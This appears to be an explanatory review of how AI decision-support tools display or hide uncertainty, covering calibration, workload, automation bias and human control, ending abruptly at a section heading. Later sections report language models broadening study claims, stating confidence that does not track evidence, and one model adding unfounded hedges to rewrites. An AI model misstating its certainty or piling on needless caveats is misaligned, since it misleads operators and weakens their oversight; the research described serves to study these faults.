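# Showing or hiding uncertainty in AI decision-support interfaces: effects on human workload and control

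## What AI decision-support tools do, and the terms needed to judge them

A decision-support system is software that gathers information, analyses it or recommends a course of action, while a person makes the decision. For example, an email program might move some messages into an "important" folder and shorten long threads to two lines. The user still decides what to answer, and a misfiled newsletter does little harm.

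The stakes are higher in pathology, where experts examine stained tissue and estimate the percentage of its cells that are tumour cells. Laboratories use this figure to judge whether a sample is fit for genetic testing. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to make this estimate on 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI program's estimate shown to them. Their estimates were better overall with the program. This kind of improvement is the usual reason for using such tools, and most of the problems described below come from tools that help on average.

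The operator is the person who uses the tool's output to make a decision, such as a doctor, an intelligence analyst or a military commander. Operators normally keep formal control, which is the authority to approve or reject the output. They also keep effective control if their own judgement of the evidence changes the decision, which depends a good deal on how the software presents its results.

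### Where in a decision the software does its work

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a four-stage model that much later research uses. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage fully, partly or not at all, independently of the others. A car's navigation system gathers traffic data, analyses it and proposes a route, but the driver still steers.

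Highlighting belongs mainly to the gathering stage because it directs the operator's attention to certain items. Clustering, which groups items that the software scores as similar, and summarising, which turns many texts into one short one, belong mainly to the analysis stage. Summarising also does some of the gathering when an operator reads only the summary, because the software has then selected the information they see.

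These operations can affect a decision even though none of them chooses anything. In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* (2025), Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue that designers who mean to support human analysis often automate it by accident. The designs they consider range from a program that only asks the operator probing questions and offers no analysis to a system that makes the decisions itself with minimal human involvement. Many decision-support tools are one step short of full automation. They present a finished recommendation, so the operator has to reason backwards from the answer to the evidence and may gradually become a passive supervisor. The paper is a conceptual argument and reports no experiment of its own. The same logic applies before any recommendation appears, because a commander who reads one paragraph distilled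 from forty field reports can choose only among the possibilities that the paragraph leaves open.

### What there is to be uncertain about

Suppose that an analyst reads this line in an automatic summary: "Northern bridge intact, passable for lorries." The line could be wrong, or less certain than it looks, for several unrelated reasons:

- **Doubtful sources.** The claim rests on one informant with a poor record.
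- **Missing or old data.** The latest photograph of the bridge dates from before a week of floods.
- **Model error.** The original report had "impassable", and the language model dropped two letters.
- **Ambiguity in the evidence itself.** The photograph shows lorries queuing on the near bank, which fits a checkpoint just as well as a broken roadway.

Each kind of doubt calls for a different response. An analyst can check a doubtful source against a second informant, replace old data with a new photograph, and look for model error by reading the original report. To resolve ambiguity, the analyst needs another fact that would distinguish a checkpoint from a broken roadway, because rereading the report does not help. A single confidence score seldom covers all four kinds of doubt, since software usually computes it from how the model processed its input. If an image classifier gives "intact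 bridge" 97%, that is a probability about a photograph that may be nine days old.

Model errors also differ in how easily people spot them. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The screen attributed each figure to an AI, but the researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors modelled on mistakes that language models had made in the same task. Workers caught 82% of misspelled numbers, such as those with swapped digits, and about 77% of real figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the accounting rules, even though a short version of the rules was at the bottom of every screen. The time and effort needed to check an output against the evidence is its verification cost, which was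 evidently much higher for some of these errors than for others. This difference is especially relevant to current systems, since *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of military decision support, notes that AI errors now tend to be plausible falsehoods and are less often obvious failures.

### Calibration

If a tool states how confident it is, the operator needs to know whether to believe it. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. If a well-calibrated tool labels 100 reports with 80% confidence each, about 80 of the labels should be right.

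| Stated confidence | Labels | Correct labels | Actual accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 15 points |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 points |

The tool is well calibrated at 60% and overconfident at 90%. Its expected calibration error, the average gap weighted by the number of labels in each group, is (60 × 15 + 40 × 0) / 100 = 9 points. An operator who skips checking the "90%" group to save time lets through fifteen mistakes instead of the expected six.

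To be useful, a score must be well calibrated and must also separate likely errors from unlikely ones, whatever form the display takes. The tool in the table got 69 of 100 labels right. If it had marked every label "69%", its calibration would have been perfect, but the scores would not have helped the operator decide which labels to check first.

### Workload and how to measure it

Workload is the demand that a task makes on a person's time and attention. AI decision-support tools exist largely to reduce workload, but displaying uncertainty may add some of it back, so any comparison between interfaces needs to measure it. Researchers do this in three ways, which do not always produce consistent results.

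The most common way to measure workload is to ask people about it. Sandra Hart and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center developed a questionnaire for this in the 1980s, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). During a task or right after it, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, along with their own effort, frustration and performance. According to the HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), the first three scales concern what the task imposes on the person, and the other three concern how the person interacts with the task.

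In the full version the person also compares the six scales two at a time, fifteen comparisons in all, and picks the one in each pair that mattered more to the workload. The number of times a scale wins is its weight, and the overall score is the weighted average:

score = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15

where r is the rating on a scale, from 0 to 100, and w is its weight, from 0 to 5. An analyst who rates mental demand at 80 and picks it in all five of its comparisons adds 5 × 80 / 15, or about 27 points, to the total from that scale alone. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, surveyed 550 studies that used or reviewed the questionnaire and judged it reliably sensitive to the changes that experimenters make. It has one weakness that matters here. An operator who has quietly stopped checking the tool's output may honestly report an easy task.

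Response time does not rely on self-report, but it is hard to interpret. In the emissions experiment, workers spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each of the rest, which could reflect practice or declining care. They spent 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on right ones, so response time did not reveal where they had encountered errors.

A third method gives the person a second task to do at the same time. If software lightens the first task, the person should have more attention for the second and do it better. *Automation*, Skitka's report on experiments for NASA in the 1990s, describes 80 students using a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map for events that needed a button press. Half of them had a monitoring aid that displayed a message when an event occurred and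 recommended a response. The aid made no significant difference to their joystick tracking. On Skitka's own short questionnaire, which she used instead of the NASA-TLX, the aided students did not rate the session as less difficult or report less effort than the others. The experiment shows that a tool can take over most of the noticing without measurably reducing the person's workload, which is a good reason to measure workload rather than infer it from what the software does. It tested only novices on one laboratory task, so it does not show that decision aids never save work.

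### Automation bias

The same experiment illustrates automation bias, the tendency to give automated output more weight than it deserves and to neglect contrary information. This bias can lead to a commission error, in which the operator acts on a wrong output. For example, a pathologist correctly estimates 30% tumour cells, sees the program's incorrect estimate of 55%, and changes the estimate. It can also lead to an omission error, in which the operator misses a problem because the system did not point it out. For example, a gauge moves into the red, but no message appears and the operator does not press the button.

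Skitka built both situations into the simulator. In six of the 100 events, the aid displayed nothing. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, compared with 0.18 for students without one. In another six events, the aid recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students knew that the instruments were always accurate and that the aid was not, but they still followed the aid in an average of 3.92 of the six. Only one student never followed it in these events. The aided group still responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 out of 100 against 84, because the aid was right so often. An evaluation based only on the total would therefore have counted the aid as a success and missed these errors.

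The aid was right 94% of the time, but the students afterwards estimated its accuracy at about 81 or 82%. They followed the aid even though they underrated it, so blind faith does not explain these results well. For this sort of reason, Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, insist on distinguishing trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. They define overreliance as accepting the system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance as rejecting it when it is right. A questionnaire about trust can miss both. Of the 22 experiments they selected for their review, 20 tested novices, which is a reason for caution about the whole field.

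Experts also follow wrong advice, though the rates in medicine look lower. In the pathology experiment, wrong advice from the program led experts to abandon a correct initial estimate in 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced pathologists relied on the program less. Rosbach and colleagues compare their figure with rates of between 6% and 11% in earlier medical studies. They also cite a meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera in which faulty decision support raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%.

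Making the software more accurate does not fix automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* highlights another finding from Lyell and Coiera, that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A more accurate tool may still lead to fewer bad decisions in total because it gives people fewer wrong outputs to accept, but they become less likely to catch the wrong outputs that remain.

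Studies of aviation and monitoring tasks established both kinds of error with older automation. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than thirty writers under an international advisory panel, reports that there is now evidence of automation bias with AI too, including in medical diagnosis. The size and persistence of this bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result. A preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts it.

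Their main example is the emissions experiment, in which people corrected fewer AI errors if a correction took extra work, or if they already had a favourable view of AI. The summary is accurate but leaves out a result that matters for design. The extra work was typing in the right value, and workers who had to do this let more errors through but also wrongly changed fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68% against 66% for the others, and that gap disappeared in the fuller statistical analysis. Bengio and colleagues also say that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour. Beck and colleagues tested this by making the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong, and found no meaningful effect on the next seven. Ten short screens may be too few to settle the question, but the result suggests that letting people see a few early mistakes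 is not a dependable way to make them careful.

### Concealment and overload

An operator with full authority to reject an output can still lose effective control of the decision through concealment or overload. Concealment occurs when the interface leaves out a weak source, an old photograph or a rival explanation, so the operator sees no reason to look further. Overload occurs when the interface shows every source, score and caveat, and the operator accepts the output without examining it because there isn't enough time to check them all. Showing more information to prevent concealment can therefore cause overload.

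## How a machine can control a decision that a person makes

In spring 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth assured a Senate committee that "humans make decisions" in war and that AI makes no lethal ones. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports this assurance and also describes how, in the war with Iran, AI tools sifted intelligence data and flagged possible targets for commanders far faster than people could have. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over such decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists "the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions" among the growing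 concerns.

Hegseth and the witnesses could both be right, because Hegseth was describing formal control and the witnesses were worried about effective control. A commander who presses an approval button for every target on a list has complete formal control but may have no effective control. The law does little to ensure effective control. According to Lyngaas, it makes commanders responsible for targeting decisions and their consequences, but it sets no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI.

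### What a person needs in order to have effective control

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the purpose of putting a person in charge of a system to be reducing risk, and argue that the person needs four things to do this. The first is causal power, meaning that their actions can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The second is epistemic access, meaning that they know enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it. The third is self-control, the ability to choose a course of action and carry it through, which an exhausted or badly bored person may lack. The fourth is fitting intentions, meaning that they want to do the job properly. On this account, anyone with the first three is morally responsible for the outcome, and an effective overseer is a morally responsible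 person who also has the right intentions.

The authority to reject an output gives a person causal power at most, and sometimes gives none. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to give a person influence, such as a stop button that doesn't work or a procedure in which nobody considers the person's input. A person with real options has causal power but may still lack knowledge, or epistemic access. For example, the analyst who reads the summary line about the northern bridge can delete it, but will see no reason to if the interface hides the age of the photograph.

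Different pressures weaken different conditions. Sterz and colleagues regard automation bias as a threat to a person's knowledge, self-control and intentions, but not to their causal power. Severe time pressure can remove causal power as well, for instance if the option to override an output disappears before anyone can use it. Accountability may make people pay closer attention because they expect to justify their actions, but someone who has to file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand. The emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues supports this concern, since workers let more errors through when a correction took extra typing.

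Supervising a mostly reliable tool also weakens a person's control over time. Attention drifts when nothing goes wrong for hours, and checking skills fade without practice. A visibly poor tool weakens control less because operators keep checking it, and a nearly perfect tool leaves few errors to catch. Tools between these extremes cause the most trouble because people relax even though the tools still make enough errors to do harm.

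Even attentive experts may find overseeing an AI unmanageable. In a study by Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, experts in psychology and computer science oversaw an AI program that had graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted to know more clearly what their job was, and where the program was strong or weak so that they could direct their effort.

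The four conditions come from conceptual analysis, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is enough, because this depends on the setting. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose to judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They warn that poor design can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. Counting harms alone will not expose this illusion, because if the tool is accurate, the harm rate will be low even when the operator approves everything unread. An evaluator therefore also has to find out what the operator contributed.

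### How a label can replace the operator's threshold

Suppose that a tool estimates the probability p that an approaching vehicle is hostile, and an operator decides whether to act against it. Acting against a harmless vehicle has a cost, C_false. Failing to act against a hostile one also has a cost, C_miss. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_false, and the expected cost of waiting is p × C_miss. Acting is therefore the better choice only if

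p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a false action is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. The operator should act only when the vehicle is more than 80% likely to be hostile.

Suppose that the tool does not display p, but labels every vehicle above 0.5 "hostile" and every other vehicle "not hostile". A vehicle at 0.6 is then labelled "hostile". If a miss is a loss of 1 unit and a false action is a loss of 4, the expected loss is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 units for acting on this vehicle and 0.6 for waiting. An operator who knew the probability would wait, but one who sees only the label cannot tell this vehicle from one at 0.99, and may well act. Over 100 such vehicles, acting every time would produce 40 false actions and a loss of 160 units, while waiting every time would produce 60 misses and a loss of 60.

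The operator in this example still authorises each action and has not changed their mind about how bad a false action is, but the software's threshold of 0.5 determines the outcome. That threshold would suit only someone who considered the two errors equally bad. Below 0.5 and above 0.8, the label leads to the same action the operator would have chosen, so a test on clear-cut cases would not reveal any loss of control. Software that highlights objects on a map also applies a threshold of this kind.

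Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, note that system designers may value outcomes differently from operators, so their model allows the software and the person to have separate thresholds. In their initial calculations they assume that both share the same values, which is not true in the example above. Resetting the software's threshold to 0.8 would help only partly, because a false action does more harm beside a school than on an empty road. The operator needs to see the probability, or at least be able to move the threshold. Either works only if the probabilities are well calibrated.

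### Measuring how much of the decision is the operator's

The most direct measure of lost control is how often people accept wrong outputs. Skitka's students did so about 65% of the time. To use this measure, researchers must know the right answers and include a comparison group that works without the tool, since some users would have made the same mistakes unaided.

Another approach is to record a person's judgement before and after they see the tool's output and count how often they switch, as Rosbach and colleagues did with their pathologists. This method distinguishes harmful switches from helpful ones. However, it makes people think for themselves first, which Sterz and colleagues suggest may put them in a better position to assess the output. The results may therefore understate the tool's influence in ordinary use, where its answer is often on the screen from the start.

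Douer and Meyer take a more mathematical approach, using Shannon's entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable something is. A decision that goes either way half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, and a decision that always goes the same way has an entropy of 0. For a tool that sorts cases into two categories, they define the operator's share of responsibility as

Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X)

where X is the operator's action and Y is the tool's output. H(X) is the entropy of the action, and H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains in the action once the output is known. The share is 1 if the actions are statistically independent of the outputs, and 0 if the outputs completely determine the actions.

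Consider a tool that flags half of all cases, and an operator who follows it 95% of the time, for flagged and unflagged cases alike. The operator then acts in half of all cases, so H(X) is 1 bit. The remaining entropy is

H(X|Y) = −(0.95 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.29 bit

The tool's output thus accounts for about 71% of the decision, and 29% remains unexplained by it. The same calculation for other rates of agreement gives these values:

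| How often the operator follows the tool | Unexplained by the tool |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bit |
| 80% | 0.72 bit |
| 90% | 0.47 bit |
| 95% | 0.29 bit |
| 99% | 0.08 bit |

The score is easy to misread because it measures only how well the tool's outputs predict the operator's actions. A sensible override and an accidental click count the same. An operator who rolled a twenty-sided die and reversed the tool's output whenever the die showed a one would also score 0.29, without looking at the evidence. An operator who always did the opposite of what the tool indicated would score 0, because the outputs would predict every action perfectly.

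The model also simplifies the working situation. Douer and Meyer apply it to two versions of a weapon system that identifies targets. One version fires only if the operator approves, and the other fires unless the operator intervenes. The model treats them alike because the operator makes the final decision in both. But intervening takes effort, so real operators may let the second version fire at targets they would not have approved in the first. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that their model assumes stable conditions and full knowledge of the automation's characteristics, and ignores time.

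### Agreement is not the same as influence

A more serious objection to measuring control by agreement is that an operator and a tool may agree because both are good at the task. Two competent radiologists who never speak to each other will likewise agree about most X-rays, because they are looking at the same bones.

The 95% example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that half of all cases are hostile, that the operator and the tool are each right 97.4% of the time, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.974² + 0.026² ≈ 95% of cases. This operator would get the same score of 0.29 bit with the tool's screen switched off. A low score is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the operator has lost control.

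The remedy is to change the tool's output while keeping the evidence the same. A researcher could show 200 analysts the same photograph and reports, labeled "hostile" for half of them and "not hostile" for the other half. If 80 of the first hundred recommend action and only 30 of the second hundred do, the label has changed the share recommending action by 50 percentage points. If the analysts are judging for themselves, the two groups should differ only by chance. The researcher can also keep the label fixed and change the evidence, which comes closer to the definition of effective control because it tests whether the decision still responds to the facts. Planting false outputs in live medical or military work would be dangerous, so these tests should be run in simulators or on past cases with known answers.

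Some influence is desirable, because an operator who ignored a reliable tool would make worse decisions. The useful comparison is therefore between the weight that people give the tool and the weight that it deserves. Douer and Meyer (2019) made this comparison in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*. Sixty students played factory inspectors who had to accept or reject items, each shown as a rectangle. Defective items tended to be longer than intact ones, but their lengths overlapped. A red or green light showed a tool's verdict. For half of the students the lengths overlapped heavily, which made their own judgement weak, and for the others they overlapped less. Every student worked with both an accurate tool, which classified 87% of items correctly, and a less accurate one, which classified 69% correctly.

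The researchers calculated what share of the decision a perfectly rational inspector would keep in each situation, and compared it with the share that the students kept:

| Student's own judgement | Tool | Optimal share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

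The largest gap is in the second row, where students with weak judgement kept almost four times the optimal share. They separated good items from bad ones less well than the tool did on its own, so having more control made their decisions worse. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light.

This experiment also offers a way around the problem of agreement. Douer and Meyer estimated the length at which each student began to reject items, once for the red light and once for the green. The distance between these two cutoffs shows how much the light changed decisions about rectangles of the same length. The students in the second row should have moved their cutoff by 3.9 standard deviations but moved it by only 2.0.

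Whereas Skitka's students relied too much on the machine, these students relied too little, possibly because they learned after every trial whether they had been right. They also knew that they were there to assess the tools, and they were judging one simple feature with no other duties to distract them. Outside the laboratory, an operator may not learn for months, if ever, whether a decision was correct, so the result does not suggest that commanders or doctors will generally be too sceptical. It does show that a high degree of human control can be a mistake when the person has little to add.

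### Is it safer to automate information than choices?

Many designers try to protect human control by letting the software gather and analyse information while leaving the choice to a person. There is some evidence for this policy. Jamieson and Skraaning discuss a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. The meta-analysts ranked the designs within each experiment, counting a design as more automated if the software did more of the work within a stage or took over a later stage, such as choosing an action. They calculated the correlation, which can range from −1 to 1, between these ranks and people's performance.

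Routine performance improved with more automation (0.51). When the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand, those who had worked with more of it performed worse (−0.34). They also understood the situation less well (−0.29). Self-rated workload tended to fall with more automation (−0.24), but this result narrowly missed statistical significance. The harm was most likely to appear when systems went from analysing information to selecting an action, which is the main evidence for having software analyse information and leaving the choice of action to people.

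Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict performance in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from experiments on their parts, so researchers should derive design principles from observing real settings. The meta-analysis is also an imperfect guide to decision support because it measured manual performance in complete breakdowns, when the automation stopped and the person took over. When a decision-support tool fails, it more often keeps running and produces a plausible wrong answer, and nothing alerts the operator to take over.

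*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when software narrows a person's choices. In the experiment, 274 people monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each, they had up to seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI system left all six actions available or greyed out all but four, two or one. The correct action was available in every emergency except the last, where every action led to a crash so that each participant experienced one.

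People with only one available action decided faster and more accurately than those with more, and felt less morally responsible for a crash. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly in accuracy or felt responsibility, so in this experiment narrowing the choice improved decisions only when it left a single action. Participants could also reject every action, but did so in under 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues suspect that this was a pseudo-option, since rejecting everything could not save the drone.

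The result also suggests that asking people whether they feel in control may not reveal how much control they have. Participants whom the software left with two of the six actions did not report significantly less responsibility than those who could choose from all six. If the software had excluded the correct action, they might have felt just as responsible for choosing between two bad ones. The experiment did not test this, because its AI was perfectly accurate until the final emergency.

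The threshold example also shows that the line between information and choice depends on how the software words its output. A tool that displays "0.6 probability of being hostile" provides information, and officially so does one that displays "hostile", but if operators always act on that word, the software has in practice selected the action. The evidence reasonably supports preferring to automate information rather than choice, provided the output leaves the operator something to decide.

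### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants. Sterz and colleagues explain that companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must identify measures that let the organisation using the system carry out this oversight. The Act does not cover systems built exclusively for military purposes, so it would not apply to the targeting tools that Congress heard about.

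One clause of Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the system's output automatically or too much, particularly if the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions. The Act's original timetable applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date by up to sixteen months.

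Awareness is a modest requirement. Skitka's students knew that the aid was fallible but usually followed its wrong recommendations. A warning in the training material might satisfy the clause on automation bias and change very little. The article's general requirement of effective oversight is more demanding. A provider could test for it before selling a system by giving experienced users the same cases with right and wrong outputs and counting how many wrong outputs they accept.

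## Summarising and clustering: how doubt disappears when many items become one

The tests described above suit outputs that are plainly right or wrong. Summaries and clusters often fail in ways that are harder to see, because an output can be correct and still sound much more certain than the evidence justifies.

### Four steps from reports to a summary

Suppose that the earlier summary line, "Northern bridge intact, passable for lorries", rests on three reports:

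- An aerial photograph, nine days old, shows the bridge standing.
- An informant with a poor record heard that lorries crossed it last week.
- A patrol could not get near the bridge because the river was in flood.

A language model writes such a line in one go, but the change is easier to follow as four steps.

| Step | Result | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Select | The photograph and the informant's report | The patrol's failure to reach the bridge |
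| Compress | "Bridge standing"; "lorries crossed" | The photograph's age, the informant's record, the word "heard" |
| Merge | "Bridge standing and lorries crossed" | The fact that each claim has only one source |
| Rephrase | "Northern bridge intact, passable for lorries" | The past tense, and the gap between "standing" and "intact" |

A human editor might defend any one of these steps. Selection is the hardest for a reader to detect. A reader who sees the word "passable" can ask how anyone knows, but can't tell from the line that a patrol tried to reach the bridge and failed.

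Omission may now be a bigger problem than invention, at least with the stronger models. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared 75 answers from each language model with experts' answers to questions about research papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro invented and distorted nothing, but GPT-5 left something out in 67 of its 75 answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 68. Checking only for false statements would have missed these omissions. The models also tended to omit the same information, so a second model would be a poor check on the first. The counts don't measure how much the omissions mattered, and the models sometimes noted pivotal points that the experts had missed.

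### Why later processing cannot bring the doubt back

A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, sets a limit on every summary. In plain words, a summary that draws only on certain sources cannot contain more information about a question than those sources do. In symbols,

I(Q;T) ≤ I(Q;S)

where Q is the true answer to the question, S is the set of sources and T is the summary. I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces the entropy of another.

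Suppose the bridge is equally likely to be passable or impassable, an entropy of 1 bit. A report gives the chance that it is passable as 95%, 60%, 40% or 5%, and these figures are well calibrated and equally common. After the report, an average of 0.63 bit of uncertainty remains, so the report supplies 0.37 bit. Now suppose the summary replaces the two higher figures with "passable" and the two lower ones with "impassable". It supplies only 0.23 bit, so more than a third of the information is lost. A second AI program that has only the summary cannot recover it.

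A summary can satisfy the inequality without losing any information. If fifty similar patrols each report whether a road was clear, and their findings are independent, the number that found it clear contains all the information in the reports about how often the road is clear. But that number cannot be used to tell whether the road got worse during the week. A summary that keeps everything relevant to its designer's question can therefore still be poor for answering a different question the operator asks later.

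A language model may also add facts from its training data or from a search. This does not break the rule, because the added facts are another source. But they may be out of date or wrong, and unless the summary marks them, the operator will assume they came from the reports.

### Three probable steps, one doubtful conclusion

Merging can also hide how doubt accumulates. Suppose an analyst makes three inferences about a column of lorries, each with 80% confidence: the lorries belong to the 4th Brigade, they are carrying fuel, and they are heading for the northern bridge. A summariser combines these into one sentence, "The 4th Brigade is moving fuel to the northern bridge."

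The sentence is true only if all three inferences are right. If they are independent, the chance of this is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

or about 51%. With five such inferences it would be 33%. The sentence reads as a fact although it is little better than a coin toss. Adding "probably" would help less than it seems to, because readers might use that word for 80% as readily as for 51%.

The calculation assumes that the inferences are independent, but real ones often aren't. If all three rest on one informant, they may be right or wrong together, and the chance that the sentence is true could be as high as 80%. If the errors never coincide, the chance could be as low as 40%. An operator who sees only the finished sentence cannot tell which figure applies.

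### How often language models broaden a claim

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether language models keep the limits on a study's claims when they summarise it. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, covering 200 abstracts from science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three changes that make a claim broader: dropping a quantity or condition, turning the past tense into the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

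One trial found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but did not affect body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group and left out the dose, the 26-week period and the lack of effect on body mass index.

The researchers also tried telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table shows what share of 100 medical abstracts, and of four models' summaries of them, contained at least one broad conclusion.

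| Text | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse in three of the four models, and Peters and Chin-Yee could only speculate why. Setting the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of their output, to zero reduced broad conclusions.

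Their best-known figure is that the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in AI summaries as in human ones. It comes from a smaller part of the study, in which GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek produced 600 summaries of the 100 medical articles. The human summaries came from *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts write for other experts. The ratio of the odds is larger than the ratio of the percentages. For example, if 40% of the human summaries had a broad conclusion, 76% of the AI summaries would, which is slightly less than twice the share.

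The study compared wording without checking whether the broader claims were true, so a change from "reduced" to "reduces" counted even if it was harmless. The models are also old. The researchers chose four in January 2024 and tested the other six in March 2025. Not every model showed the fault, as summaries from the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. Later studies have used newer models, but for different tasks.

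In one of these later studies, *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people one-sentence research findings in different wordings. Some were unqualified, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", while others were in the past tense or contained a hedge such as "might". Laypeople considered the unqualified claims more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them higher still. A specialist may therefore read an unqualified claim with reservations that a commander or a patient does not share.

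### Hedges that do not follow the evidence

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training may explain some of the missing caution. Developers often train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and if raters prefer confident and widely applicable answers, the models learn to produce them. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) cites a similar finding by Ulmer and colleagues, that models prioritise helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty.

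Their own experiment shows that models can misstate doubt even when they receive it in numerical form. They gave nine models simulated predictions and asked for one phrase describing how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and another describing how certain the prediction was. The two differ because a forecast of 60% might rest on fifty past cases or on nine hundred. The models usually repeated the same phrase for the same input, but their phrases did not reliably rise and fall with the numbers, and they did considerably worse on certainty than on likelihood. Giving them the exact figures, so that they had nothing to calculate, did not solve the problem. Six of the nine were small open models, but the test also included GPT-5.4.

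Some recent models have the opposite fault of adding unfounded doubt. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to revise paragraphs from research papers to withstand peer review. From GPT-5.5 on, the GPT models' revisions contained clearly more qualifications with no basis in the text than the originals did. GPT-6-astra added the most. Its revisions of paragraphs that analysed results contained 1.30 of these qualifications per 100 words, compared with 0.04 in the originals. It also toned down 38% of the original claims and retracted 8%.

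Two doctoral students checked GPT-6-astra's rewrites against the full papers and found that most of the retractions corrected real overstatements, but most of the added qualifications were redundant. The models added no such qualifications when the researchers asked only for polishing, so the amount of hedging depended heavily on the request, even though the evidence was the same.

The main experiment tested rewriting, which, unlike summarising, does not have to make the text much shorter. In a second task, which was closer to summarising, the models wrote paragraphs from a sheet listing a paper's methods and results. The prompt did not mention review, but GPT-6-astra still put at least one unsupported qualification in every discussion paragraph, while most of the other models added few.

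A "may" or "reportedly" in every line of a summary is no more useful to an operator than the 69% score on every label in the earlier example. Added hedges can also make text less readable. In a small study by Liao and colleagues, people found the rewrites harder to read, whereas AI reviewers gave higher scores to rewrites that addressed a reviewer's concerns. A developer who used an AI program to grade summaries might therefore reward caveats that make the summaries less useful to people.

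### How a summary can change the tone

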